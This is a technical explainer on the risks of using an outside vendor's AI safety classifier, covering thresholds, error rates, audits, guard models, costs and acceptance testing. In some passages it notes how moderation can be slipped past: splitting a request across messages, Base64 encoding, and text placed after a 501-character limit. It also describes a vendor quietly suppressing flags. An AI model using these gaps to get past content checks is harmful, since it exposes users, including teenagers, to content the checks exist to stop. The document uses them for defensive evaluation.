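# Supply chain risk when an outside vendor's model decides what is harmful

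## How safety classification works and what a vendor takes over

A safety classifier is a model that reads a text or an image and scores how likely it is to be harmful. Companies that run chatbots, forums or writing tools use one to catch threats, sexual content, instructions for crimes and signs of self-harm, both in what users write and in what an AI model writes back. Many of these companies, called *operators* here, use a classifier run by another company, the *vendor*. The operator's product sends each item to the vendor over the internet, and the vendor returns scores and flags for it, together called the *verdict*. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) names Grammarly, which makes a writing assistant, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as users of such a service.

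Renting a model saves the operator the work of training and running one. But the rented model decides what users may write and read, and the operator cannot inspect how it works or stop the vendor from changing or withdrawing it. Security specialists call this kind of exposure supply chain risk, which is the risk of harm from products and services that an organisation gets from others.

### One message, start to finish

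Suppose a student types into a tutoring chat that she hates her maths teacher and could kill him. The product's server sends her message to the vendor before letting it reach the chatbot. In OpenAI's format, the verdict contains one overall yes-or-no flag, plus a yes-or-no entry and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. A higher score means more confidence that the text belongs in that category, and a text can belong to several categories at once.

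Suppose the vendor's model scores a message to a chatbot 0.42 for violence and 0.35 for threatening harassment (invented figures). The operator's code compares these scores with a threshold, above which the operator blocks the message or sends it for review. If the threshold is 0.5, the message goes to the chatbot. If it is 0.4, the violence score exceeds it, so the code either blocks the message or lets it through and queues a copy for staff to review. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* gives an example in which the service refuses a request because its sexual-content score of 0.3 exceeds the threshold of 0.1, although its self-harm score of 0.05 is below that category's own threshold of 0.1.

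If the message passes, the chatbot writes a reply, which goes through the same check before the student sees it, because a harmless question can draw a harmful answer. This second check can also flag a harmless reply. A refusal to explain how to build a weapon still mentions weapons, and OpenAI warns that such a reply can be flagged. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends separate settings for prompts and replies, since the operator mostly worries about manipulation and leaked data in prompts, and about harmful or off-brand text in replies.

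Different vendors' scores measure different things. OpenAI's score is confidence that a category applies, so a still from a war film can score above 0.8 for violence without being especially gruesome. Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes a severity scale from 0 to 7, which rates how bad the consequences of showing the content would be. Google Cloud reports confidence in three levels, and their names are easy to misread. An operator who sets a filter to "High" gets the fewest flags, because the filter then acts only when its confidence is high.

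A verdict also covers only what the classifier received. Google Cloud's service classifies each prompt and each reply separately, without using earlier messages, and does not decode text in Base64 or similar encodings. If a student spreads a harmful request over five messages that each look innocent, the service classifies each one as harmless.

### Recall, false positive rate and threshold

Two numbers describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold. *Recall* is the share of harmful items it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items it flags. Most surprises in a classifier's results arise because these two rates have different denominators.

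Students send a hypothetical tutoring chat service 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 0.5% are harmful. The service's classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. All figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches 4,500 harmful messages, misses 500 and wrongly flags 9,950. Only 31% of the flagged messages are harmful (a share known as *precision*). Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so a 1% error rate on harmless text is enough to make false flags outnumber correct ones. If the service blocks every flagged message, it blocks about ten thousand harmless ones a day. If it sends them to staff instead, staff have to read 14,450 messages a day. These figures cover only the students' messages, and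 checking one reply to each would double the number of calls.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the service raises it and the false positive rate drops to 0.2% while recall drops to 75% (also invented figures), wrong flags fall from 9,950 to 1,990 and missed messages rise from 500 to 1,250. No setting is right for every product. Google Cloud advises against using its most sensitive level for general harmful content because it blocks too much harmless text, but says that level may suit detecting attempts to manipulate the model, where a miss is more serious. It also suggests starting in a mode that only logs violations, so that the operator can see the likely block rate before users are affected.

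Often the operator has not chosen the threshold. Mistral sets its default to whatever performs best on its internal test set. Microsoft filters text at medium severity and above by default for models that customers deploy from its catalogue. Software between the operator and the vendor can add a further rule. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation* describes a code library that rejects a text when OpenAI flags it or when any category score exceeds 0.5. An operator who keeps that library's default is using a blocking policy set by OpenAI and Mozilla.ai.

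The operator also cannot simply look up recall and the false positive rate. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the model's accuracy per category as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds in a single number between 0 and 1. It ranges from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These differences are useful to know, particularly for a service with teenage users, but the operator cannot work out from AUPRC how many harmful messages a threshold of 0.4 would miss. AUPRC also depends on how common harmful items are in the test set, and OpenAI ran these tests in September 2024. The tutoring service would have to label a sample of its own traffic to fill in the table above.

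### The arrangements in use

The simplest arrangement is a separate moderation endpoint, an internet address that accepts content and returns a verdict. OpenAI's is free, accepts text and images, and runs a classifier based on GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2024. Mistral, a French AI company, offers an endpoint for text that runs mistral-moderation-2603. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety also classifies text and images. The operator decides when to call the endpoint and what to do with the result.

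Each vendor defines harm differently. Mistral's eleven categories include tailored medical, legal and financial advice, and OpenAI has no category for any of these. OpenAI splits self-harm into a general category, stated intent, and instructions, while Mistral has a single category. Definitions within a category can also be narrow. OpenAI's hate category covers only protected groups, so hateful content about chess players counts as harassment. A tutoring service that changes vendors therefore changes its content policy, unless someone maps the old categories onto the new ones by hand.

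In a second arrangement, the company that runs the chatbot returns the scores along with the generated reply. An operator who calls one of OpenAI's models can add a moderation setting to the request and get verdicts on both the input and the output without a separate call. The model still generates its answer as usual, so the operator has to check the verdict before showing the text. This is awkward for products that stream, or display a reply word by word as the model writes it, because the scores arrive only once the reply is complete, and a user could already have read it all by then. With Mistral, the operator sets thresholds in the chat request, and Mistral blocks an offending message before it reaches the model. These guardrails check only the input, so the operator still has to send replies to the separate endpoint to have them checked.

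Cloud providers also sell guardrail services that return a decision rather than only a score. Operators can use Google Cloud's service, Model Armor, with models hosted elsewhere. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) explains that the ApplyGuardrail function in Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails checks any text without calling a generating model. The operator labels the text as input or output, and the response shows whether the guardrail intervened. If it did, the response contains either a stock refusal or the original text with personal details masked, such as a placeholder in place of a user's name. The vendor then changes what the chatbot or the user receives. Microsoft's equivalent, in its Foundry platform, uses the Azure AI Content Safety classifiers. Microsoft lets operators of AI agents check user input, final output, the agent's calls to outside tools and what those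 tools return, though the tool checks are still in preview.

An operator can also use a general language model instead of a specialised classifier. Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide to moderating with its Claude models, describes a prompt that contains the message and a list of forbidden categories. The model is asked for a structured answer with a risk level from 0 to 3, the categories violated, and an explanation. The operator might then block high-risk messages automatically and send users with many medium-risk ones to human review. The operator writes the policy as text in the prompt, and small edits to it can change how a message is classified. In Anthropic's example, a comment that it is a great time to invest in gold passes when the prompt only lists "Specialized Advice" as a category, but is a violation when the prompt defines that category to include guidance on investments.

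The cost depends heavily on the model. For a billion posts a month of 100 characters each, Anthropic estimates $3,610 with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, and $180,500 with the larger Claude Opus 5. These estimates cover the posts' text but not the instructions sent with it. When posts this short are sent one at a time, the instructions are several times longer than the post, so the real cost with either model would be well above the estimate.

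The last arrangement is a gateway, which is software that routes an application's calls to several AI services and stores the keys to them. LiteLLM, one such gateway, lists more than fifty guardrail options, including OpenAI's endpoint, Azure, Bedrock, Model Armor and a general model that scores each request from 0 to 100. The operator names the check in a configuration file, and the gateway can run it before, during or after the call to the chatbot, as LiteLLM's *OpenAI Moderation* describes. The operator can then switch vendors by editing a few lines of that file.

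Some gateways also supply the classifier. Cloudflare's gateway runs Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model (a safety classifier whose weights anyone can download), on the company's own machines. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, the operator can set each hazard category to flag, ignore or block, separately for prompts and replies, and each evaluation typically adds about half a second. A second, smaller classifier checks for prompt injection, an attempt to slip instructions into the text a model reads. The operator therefore depends on a gateway company, its hosting service and two models, though the feature looks like one switch in a dashboard.

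### What can go wrong upstream, and what the operator gives up

*Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a software supply chain attack as one in which an intruder breaks into a vendor's network and plants malicious code in its software before the vendor sends it to customers. In the best-known case, intruders reached the server where SolarWinds, an IT management company, built its Orion product, and they inserted a backdoor. SolarWinds then delivered the backdoor to its customers through routine updates. Researchers discovered the backdoor in December 2020.

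A rented classifier fits this definition imperfectly, because the model stays on the vendor's servers and the operator receives only its verdicts. Renting has an advantage here, since an intruder on those servers would not get a foothold inside the operator's network the way the SolarWinds attackers did. But the operator also has no installed copy to scan, compare with an earlier one, or roll back. CISA observes that organisations rarely control their whole software supply chain and cannot compel everyone in it to act quickly after a compromise. An operator using a hosted model depends on the vendor even to learn that a compromise has happened.

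A software bill of materials (SBOM), a tool from conventional software security, is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their suppliers. NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, likens it to a list of ingredients. The current official baseline, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), applies to all software. However, ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian cyber security centre that helped write it, notes that AI systems and cloud services may need additional elements. This caveat covers a rented classifier, which is both an AI system and a cloud service.

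An attestation is a signed statement, which another party can check, about how software was built or what is running on a machine. It needs protection against the party that issues it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists subverting attestation and lying about which model is running among the threats from a company that deploys a model.

An operator that rents a model loses control of its version. OpenAI and Mistral both plan to keep improving the models behind their endpoints, and both warn that policies built on scores may need recalibration. The tutoring service's threshold would stay the same while the meaning of the scores changed.

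It also can no longer be sure that the verdict it receives is the one the classifier produced. A verdict is a short record of numbers and flags, and a false "harmless" looks exactly like a true one. If someone at the vendor or in a gateway suppressed one in ten of the tutoring service's correct flags, 450 more harmful messages would get through each day. The daily total of flags would fall by only 3%, from 14,450 to 14,000, which ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide.

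The operator also depends on the vendor to keep every user's messages confidential. The vendor has to read a message to judge it, so all 1,000,000 daily messages leave the service, including the 985,550 that are never flagged. Google Cloud states that Model Armor processes content in memory and discards it unless the customer turns on logging. An operator can rely on such a promise but can't observe whether the vendor keeps it.

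Fault is hard to assign when one of the 500 missed messages leads to harm, because the vendor trained the model, the operator accepted a threshold, and a gateway may have applied a different one. Vendors leave the decision to block to the customer. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions, and Google Cloud makes the calling service responsible for carrying out a block. Ansari cites Kontosis's analysis of the EU's AI Act, which found that the Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models but leaves accountability for harm at the point of use largely unresolved.

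## Choosing between a vendor's classifier and one run in-house

The tutoring service can download a guard model and run it on its own machines, where no outside company can change or withdraw it and no student's message has to leave the service. It can also run a guard model alongside a vendor's classifier. In published tests, the better guard models match or beat the commercial moderation services, but results depend heavily on how each test defines harm, so an operator should try the candidates on its own traffic before choosing. Classification costs little compared with the wages of the people who review flagged messages. The best reasons to stay with a vendor are that its staff keep the model running and that it sees new abuse across many customers at once.

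### How accurate the commercial services are

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial services using the same access as any customer. Over several months of 2024, they sent more than five million queries to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The texts came from four public datasets, each split about evenly between hateful and harmless. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate. SBIC and ToxiGen contain mostly implicit hate, which relies on stereotype and insinuation instead of slurs. A language model wrote part of ToxiGen.

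Each cell below gives the share of hateful texts the service missed, then the share of harmless texts it wrongly flagged, in per cent.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1 / 7.5 | 20.0 / 44.2 | 25.1 / 12.9 | 51.9 / 7.2 |
| Google | 1.8 / 58.4 | 4.0 / 76.8 | 22.4 / 50.3 | 35.5 / 39.1 |
| Microsoft | 28.1 / 20.4 | 10.3 / 61.2 | 42.0 / 32.0 | 63.9 / 16.4 |
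| OpenAI | 25.6 / 17.1 | 8.9 / 41.1 | 53.4 / 9.0 | 33.2 / 5.6 |
| Perspective | 20.9 / 3.3 | 20.6 / 42.3 | 55.0 / 21.8 | 75.4 / 1.2 |

The ToxiGen figures for OpenAI's service are probably wrong. On an evenly split dataset they imply 80.6% accuracy, but the same table gives 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier paper on the project, reports a miss rate of 56.0%. With a false positive rate of 3.3%, that would give the stated 70.3% accuracy, so the service most likely missed over half of ToxiGen's hateful texts rather than a third.

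No service did well on all four datasets. Google's caught nearly all the explicit hate but also flagged most of the harmless texts. Amazon's did well on Civil Comments, but according to the 2024 paper, Amazon may have trained its model on that data, which may partly explain the result. A tutoring service should expect lower false positive rates than these, because the harmless texts in the datasets, unlike most maths questions, often discuss race, religion or sexuality.

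The audit's main measure for each targeted group is a version of ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one; 50% is no better than guessing. It gives error rates for particular groups only as examples. On Civil Comments, OpenAI's service ranged from 72% for texts about LGBTQIA+ people to 87% for texts about Latinx people, and Amazon's from 85% to 96%. Google's fell to 45% for texts about disabled people. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385. In general, the services flagged too many harmless texts about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and missed too much hate against disabled, Asian and Latinx people.

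To find out why, the researchers swapped identity words in otherwise identical sentences. "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36 on average across the services, and "Being Jewish is fun" scored 0.40. They also read about two thousand of the errors. The services had wrongly flagged neutral mentions of a group, replies that condemned hate, and slurs reclaimed by their targets. They had missed hateful texts that lacked an identity word or included cheerful words such as "lucky". Such a filter could therefore cause more trouble for a student writing a history essay on antisemitism than for a classmate who expresses hatred indirectly.

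Hartmann and colleagues recommend that vendors disclose which model and version they run, document where it fails, recalibrate it with the communities affected, and give customers proper guidance on thresholds. They strongly oppose fully automated use without safeguards. The guidance on thresholds is the most useful of these to an operator. On SBIC, OpenAI's service had a ROC AUC of 81% but an accuracy of only 67%, which suggests that its scores separated hateful from harmless texts better than its flags did. A customer can close part of that gap by changing the threshold.

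The audit's figures are out of date. OpenAI's current moderation model dates from September 2024, after the audit's last queries, and Azure AI Content Safety is a different product from the one tested.

### Guard models against commercial services

Two newer benchmarks compare guard models with commercial services. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tests them in English and seven Southeast Asian languages and reports AUPRC, the measure that OpenAI also publishes. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports F1, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, on six public test sets of prompts and a new one on finance, medicine and law. All measures in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100.

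| Classifier | AUPRC, English | AUPRC, Southeast Asian languages | F1, public sets | F1, finance, medicine and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guard models* | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 90.6 | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 | 83.2 | 68.4 | 17.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | – | – | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| ExpGuard 7B | – | – | 85.7 | 93.3 |
| *Commercial services* | | | | |
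| OpenAI | 88.0 | 78.3 | 36.7 | 0.5 |
| Lakera Guard | 82.4 | 72.6 | – | – |
| Azure | 80.0 | 74.5 | 48.1 | 14.1 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 | – | – |
| Perspective | – | – | 32.3 | 0.3 |

ExpGuard's makers, at the Korean university KAIST and KakaoBank, ran the second comparison and wrote its specialist test, which makes ExpGuard's own lead somewhat less convincing. They had no stake in Llama Guard or WildGuard, which also beat the vendors easily. Some of the people who wrote the first benchmark work at Google, which makes ShieldGemma and Model Armor, but neither did especially well. That benchmark puts Azure and Model Armor at a disadvantage because they return a few coarse levels, while AUPRC rewards finely graded scores.

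The near-zero scores in the last column mostly reflect a difference in policy. For example, one of the harmful requests is for ways to obscure high "haircuts", the discounts that lenders apply to risky assets, but OpenAI's categories don't cover misleading financial accounts. On a public test set that OpenAI released, the scores are close: 79.0 for OpenAI's service, 80.6 for Azure's, 79.1 for Llama Guard 3 and 77.3 for ExpGuard. A bank should take the last column seriously, but it means very little for a maths tutor.

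A single model's score can vary just as much. Qwen3Guard marks some texts as "controversial", and its user decides whether those count as unsafe. In *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), counting them as unsafe raised the 8B model's F1 from 76.0 to 91.4 on the Aegis test set but lowered it from 82.8 to 68.9 on ToxicChat. Wang and Li's own guard model has the highest average in their English prompt table, 87.1, but they tested no commercial service. The software company ServiceNow reports in *AprielGuard* (2025) that its model outperforms other open guard models, but it didn't test a commercial service either.

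An average score can also hide a failure that matters to a particular product. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 8B misjudged over 99% of the pairs in which a harmless prompt drew a harmful reply, often labeling both safe. The tutoring service checks replies to catch such cases.

An operator can also run a general-purpose model in-house and write the policy into the prompt. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven general-purpose models judged real posts for rudeness, intolerance and threats, using the one-sentence rules of the social network Bluesky. Three of the models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Depending on the test, these three had recall of 81–97% and false positive rates of 0–9%. The four proprietary models, which included GPT-5, had recall of 72–98%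 and false positive rates of 1–7%. On rudeness, the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators about as often as people agreed with each other.

Both kinds of model also had practical problems in the experiment. One of the small models exceeded its output limit on 60 posts and gave no verdict, and the researchers left those posts out of its score. Microsoft's cloud content filter blocked 521 posts before GPT-5 could judge them, and the researchers counted each block as a "yes".

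General models also did well in *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark covering several media, taking two of the top three places. The best had a combined score of 91.9, against 86.0 for the best specialised guard. But the largest of the general models has 311 billion parameters, far more than a small operator could run.

### Cost and staff

According to Hartmann and colleagues, OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective API were free in 2024, Microsoft charged $0.40 per thousand calls, Amazon charged $0.0001 per hundred characters, and Google charged $0.0005 per hundred characters. If each of the tutoring service's 1,000,000 daily messages is 100 characters long (an invented length), Amazon would cost $100 a day, Microsoft $400 and Google $500. The free option was limited to 25 queries a second. Messages and replies together average 23 a second over a whole day, so the evening homework peak would exceed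 that limit.

Wang and Li report that their in-house model answers 95% of requests within 275 milliseconds. A machine that took 275 milliseconds for each text and processed them one at a time would check 3.6 texts a second, so the service would need seven machines for its average load. At an assumed dollar an hour each, they would cost $168 a day. Using machines that process several texts at once would lower that cost, and adding spare capacity for the evening would raise it.

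Reviewing the flags costs much more. At 30 seconds per message, staff need 120 hours to review the 14,450 messages flagged every day. At $18 an hour, the rate Tasawong and colleagues paid their annotators, that costs about $2,170 a day. A classifier with half as many false flags would save about $750 a day, more than any of these vendors charges to check the messages. An operator comparing prices should therefore compare false positive rates first.

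Running a classifier in-house also takes engineers who can deploy it, notice when it stalls at night, patch the software around it and retest it after every change. A company that already runs its own models can add this to its existing work, but a tutoring start-up with three developers probably can't. That alone may be reason enough for the start-up to use a vendor's classifier.

### Who reacts faster to new abuse

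The best argument for a vendor is the amount of abuse it sees. Suppose a new coded slur appears in one message per million. The tutoring service, with a million messages a day, would need most of a year to collect 300 examples. Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, so it would have received 500 examples on the first day. A vendor in that position can notice the slur, pay specialists to label it, and retrain the model. This protects every customer, including those the slur has not reached yet, without the operator installing anything. Jailbreaks, the prompts that people circulate to get around a chatbot's rules, also spread across products, and an operator working alone will usually encounter them late.

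How much of this advantage customers get depends on the vendor. Model Armor by default keeps no traffic, which is good for privacy but leaves little to retrain on. Some vendors are also slow to use what they could learn. OpenAI's documentation in 2026 still describes its September 2024 model, and the 2025 audit found biases that researchers had described years earlier in other hate-speech models.

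An operator running its own classifier can respond faster than a vendor to abuse that is specific to one community. If pupils at one school invent a cruel nickname for a classmate, no vendor will retrain its model to catch it. *AprielGuard* describes how some guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, read the policy as text along with each message. The operator of such a model can add a sentence about the nickname and use the new policy the same day, after checking that the change hasn't broken anything else.

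### Running both

An operator with both kinds of classifier can block a message when either one flags it. If each had 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors were unrelated, the pair would catch 99% of harmful messages and wrongly flag about 2% of harmless ones. In practice the gain in recall would be smaller, because classifiers tend to miss the same things. For example, all five services in the 2025 audit struggled with implicit hate.

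A cheaper design has the guard model judge every message and forwards only the uncertain cases to the vendor, which keeps most messages in-house. This depends on the guard model giving uncertain cases intermediate scores, but Tasawong and colleagues found that the three models they examined mostly gave ambiguous texts scores close to 0 or 1. An operator who wants this design should first check that the forwarded cases include most of the guard model's mistakes.

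| Option | Risks it removes | Risks it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor only | Neglected updates; failures of the operator's own machines | Unannounced changes, outages and withdrawal; every message goes to another company; no proof of which model answered |
| Guard model only | Changes or withdrawal by a vendor; messages sent outside | A model that grows stale; outages at night with nobody on call; dependence on one or two engineers |
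| Both | Reliance on a single classifier | Two systems to test and maintain; a rule for disagreements; some messages still go outside |

### Limits that appear only in testing

Perspective API shows how much a vendor's documentation can leave out. Jigsaw published more than most vendors, including model cards and advice on thresholds. Even so, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes three properties that would surprise a customer who had read only the public description.

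The service scored only the first 501 characters of each text, and the published documentation did not mention this limit. If a student pasted in a 2,000-character essay that ended with a threat, the service never processed the threat. Public benchmarks would hardly reveal this because their texts are short, averaging 48 words in Civil Comments and 18 in ToxiGen. An operator can find such a limit in an afternoon by placing a plainly harmful sentence after 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 characters of harmless text and comparing the scores.

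Jigsaw also normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, which makes a high score look more certain than it is when toxic texts are rarer. Suppose nine out of ten texts scoring 0.9 in such a dataset are toxic, which is odds of 9 to 1. The tutoring service has 199 harmless messages for every harmful one, so the odds fall to 9 to 199, and only about 4% of its messages scoring 0.9 would be toxic. A developer who reads 0.9 as "90% likely" and blocks those messages automatically would mostly block harmless ones.

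The third surprise was that the instructions for labelling the training data were broader than Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment. Under the definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion. Labellers were told to mark a comment as toxic if it had either property. A student who swears at a difficult integral is rude but drives nobody away, so the message isn't toxic under the definition, but a model trained on those labels could well flag it.

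Changing the threshold cannot fix a mismatch of that kind if it is large enough. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's scores, compared with human judgements of incivility, had an F1 of at most 0.33 at every threshold. Jigsaw also retrained the model without notice, so a customer who had found these limits would still have had to keep checking.

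### The acceptance test

An acceptance test measures each candidate classifier on the operator's own traffic before deployment. Vendors are unlikely to have trained on that traffic, and it contains the slang, languages and subjects that the classifier will have to handle. The operator should write down its definition of harm and the results it will accept before seeing any scores, because it is easy to justify a lower standard afterwards.

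**Decide how many examples to label.** Suppose the service wants to confirm 90% recall to within two percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence. The number of harmful examples it needs is

n = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 865

where 1.96 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95% confidence. With 100 examples the margin is about six points, and a margin of one point takes 3,458. The figure applies to each result separately, so measuring recall for self-harm this precisely takes 865 examples of self-harm. Harmless messages are much easier to find. About 9,500 of them are enough to measure a 1% false positive rate to within 0.2 points.

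One message in 200 is harmful, so a random sample would need 173,000 messages to yield 865 harmful ones. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take more than 1,400 hours and cost $26,000 at $18 an hour. Labelling only flagged messages would be far cheaper, but it would be useless for measuring recall because it would leave out every harmful message the classifier missed.

A workable compromise is to pool suspicious messages from several sources, such as user reports, a keyword list and whatever the candidate classifiers flag at very low thresholds. Suppose the pool holds 50,000 of a day's messages and one in ten is harmful. A random sample of 8,650 would then supply the 865 harmful examples. The operator also has to sample the other 950,000 messages to see how much harm the pool missed. If people read 3,000 of them and find nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% (the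 upper limit is roughly three divided by the number read). That would mean 950 harmful messages a day outside the pool, and recall that looked like 90% could be 76%. If they read 30,000 and find nothing harmful, recall could still be as low as 88%. Labeling all 38,650 messages would then cost about $5,800. A small operator may reasonably label fewer if it keeps the wider margin of error in mind.

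**The messages need careful labelling.** Even a low error rate can distort the result. If a reader wrongly marks 1% of the harmless messages in that sample as harmful, 78 false examples join the 865 real ones. A classifier that rightly passes all 78 will seem to have 83% recall when it really has 90%. A second person should check every "harmful" label, and a third should settle disagreements. In the study by Chou and colleagues, human moderators gave the same answer on rudeness for 83% to 92% of posts. Tasawong and colleagues used four annotators per item for their most contested material and labelled texts without a clear majority "sensitive". The tutoring service could do the same and report its results with and without those texts.

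**The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.** The operator runs every candidate on the labelled set and keeps the raw scores so it can try any threshold later. Of the two thresholds considered earlier, the higher one produces 7,960 fewer wrong flags a day but 750 more misses, or about 10.6 fewer wrong flags per extra miss. The lower threshold is therefore better whenever a miss does more harm than 10.6 wrong flags. If a wrong flag only takes up 30 seconds of a reviewer's time, which costs 15 cents, the break-even point is $1.59 per miss. Missing a suicide note is far worse than losing $1.59, and missing a swear word may be less bad, so each category needs its own threshold. If the service blocks flagged messages automatically, a wrong flag does more harm because a student goes without help.

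The customary threshold of 0.5 is not necessarily the best one. Tasawong and colleagues found that F1 for both Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma peaked at a threshold of around 0.1. The operator should pick the threshold on one part of the labelled set and measure recall on another, because the threshold that scores best on a given sample does so partly by chance. The 865 examples should go in the part used to measure recall.

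**Averages can hide failures.** The operator should break the results down by category, language and message length, and test replies separately from prompts. It can also repeat the audit's swaps on its own harmless sentences, replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" or "straight" with "gay", to see whether the verdict changes. Swaps need almost no labelling, so even an operator that can't afford the full test can run them. If a candidate's recall seems unusually good, the operator should also check its false positive rate because, as *Omni-UBench* points out, a classifier can get a high safety score by flagging almost everything.

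### What running in-house leaves unsolved

A guard model also comes from a supplier, who chose its training data and definition of harm and could have shipped tampered weights. Its training can depend on commercial vendors too. Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write harmful prompts for ExpGuard, took labels from three proprietary models, and used OpenAI's moderation verdicts to select real conversations for the training set. An operator that downloads ExpGuard to avoid OpenAI's judgement still inherits a little of it. Licences can also narrow the choice. *AprielGuard* lists WildGuard, one of the strongest models in the table above, as lacking a permissive licence.

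A classifier run in-house stays the same until someone replaces it, but abuse keeps changing, and a newer release is not always better. Llama Guard 4 scored below Llama Guard 3 both in Wang and Li's English prompt tests (72.4 against 76.2) and in the average over all prompts in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (72.5 against 80.2). An operator who upgraded just because the version number was higher could have lost recall, so operators have to repeat the acceptance test for each new release.

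The alternative is to repair the existing model. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) simulated this 100 times for a small add-on classifier working with Llama Guard 3. Each simulation allowed up to four attempts at repair, each using 300 newly labelled texts, and used another 300 texts to check the result. A repair passed the check in 79 of the 100 cases. In those 79, recall rose in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of only 1.4 percentage points. False flags hardly changed. The cases where repair failed had started with a median recall of 71%, compared with 79% where it succeeded, so repair tended to fail where the classifier was already missing more harmful text.

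## Listing every outside party the verdict depends on

A verdict usually passes through software from several companies, and the operator has a contract with only some of them. With a full list of these companies, the operator can quickly check whether a newly reported flaw affects its product, and whether its backup classifier would fail at the same time as its main one. If the classifier runs on a vendor's servers, however, the operator has to trust the vendor for much of the list.

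### Tracing a verdict back

Suppose the tutoring service calls OpenAI's moderation endpoint through LiteLLM. The easiest way to trace a verdict is to start in the service's own code and work outward. The lock file, which records the exact version of every installed package, lists the client library that formats each request and reads the answer. The gateway's configuration file lists the vendor and the model. For anything further, the service has to rely on what the vendor publishes or agrees to disclose.

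| Party | Effect on the verdict | Where to find its name |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the client library | Formats the request; may add a blocking rule | Lock file |
| Maker of the gateway | Chooses the vendor and holds the keys; may apply a threshold | Lock file, gateway configuration |
| Vendor | Runs the classifier | Gateway configuration |
| Developer of the base model | Made the model that the vendor adapted | Vendor's model documentation |
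| Cloud host | Runs the vendor's machines | Vendor's list of subprocessors |
| Other subprocessors | Often none, but they may handle messages | Vendor's list of subprocessors |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is both the vendor and the developer of the base model, GPT-4o. Cloudflare runs both the gateway and the classifier, but Meta made the classifier's model.

Subprocessors are other companies that receive the operator's user data from the vendor. A list of them omits the developer of a model that the vendor downloaded and runs itself, because that developer never receives that data. It also omits contractors who labelled the training data, although their labels shape every verdict. The operator should ask the vendor separately whose work can change a verdict.

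Some suppliers are easy to miss. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at the three companies involved the same outside testing firm. An operator that treated two of these companies as independent vendors would have had little reason to ask who tested their models.

### When two vendors count as one

An operator might pay for a second vendor so that it still gets verdicts when the first one fails. Suppose each vendor is unavailable 0.2% of the time, or about 17.5 hours a year. If their outages are unrelated, both will be down together for about two minutes a year. If a quarter of each vendor's downtime comes from a cloud host they share, both will be down together for about 4.4 hours. (These figures are invented.)

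A shared base model has a similar effect on recall. If two classifiers with 90% recall make unrelated errors, the pair misses only 50 of the tutoring service's harmful messages a day. Suppose instead that half of each classifier's misses are the same messages, because of a weakness in the base model, and the rest are unrelated. The pair then misses about 5.3%, or 263 a day. The service could not tell from invoices with two brand names that the classifiers share a base model.

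Which failures the vendors share depends on what they have in common:

| What they share | Failures that affect both | Failures that can affect only one |
|---|---|---|
| The same downloaded model, each with its own copy | Blind spots; jailbreaks that work on that model; tampering before the download | Outages; later changes to one copy |
| A model hosted by a third company | Blind spots; that company's outages, unannounced changes and withdrawal of the model | Faults in one vendor's own software |
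| A cloud host | The host's outages; an intruder who controls the host | Blind spots; changes to one model |
| A gateway | The gateway's outages; theft of the keys it holds | Blind spots; changes at one vendor |

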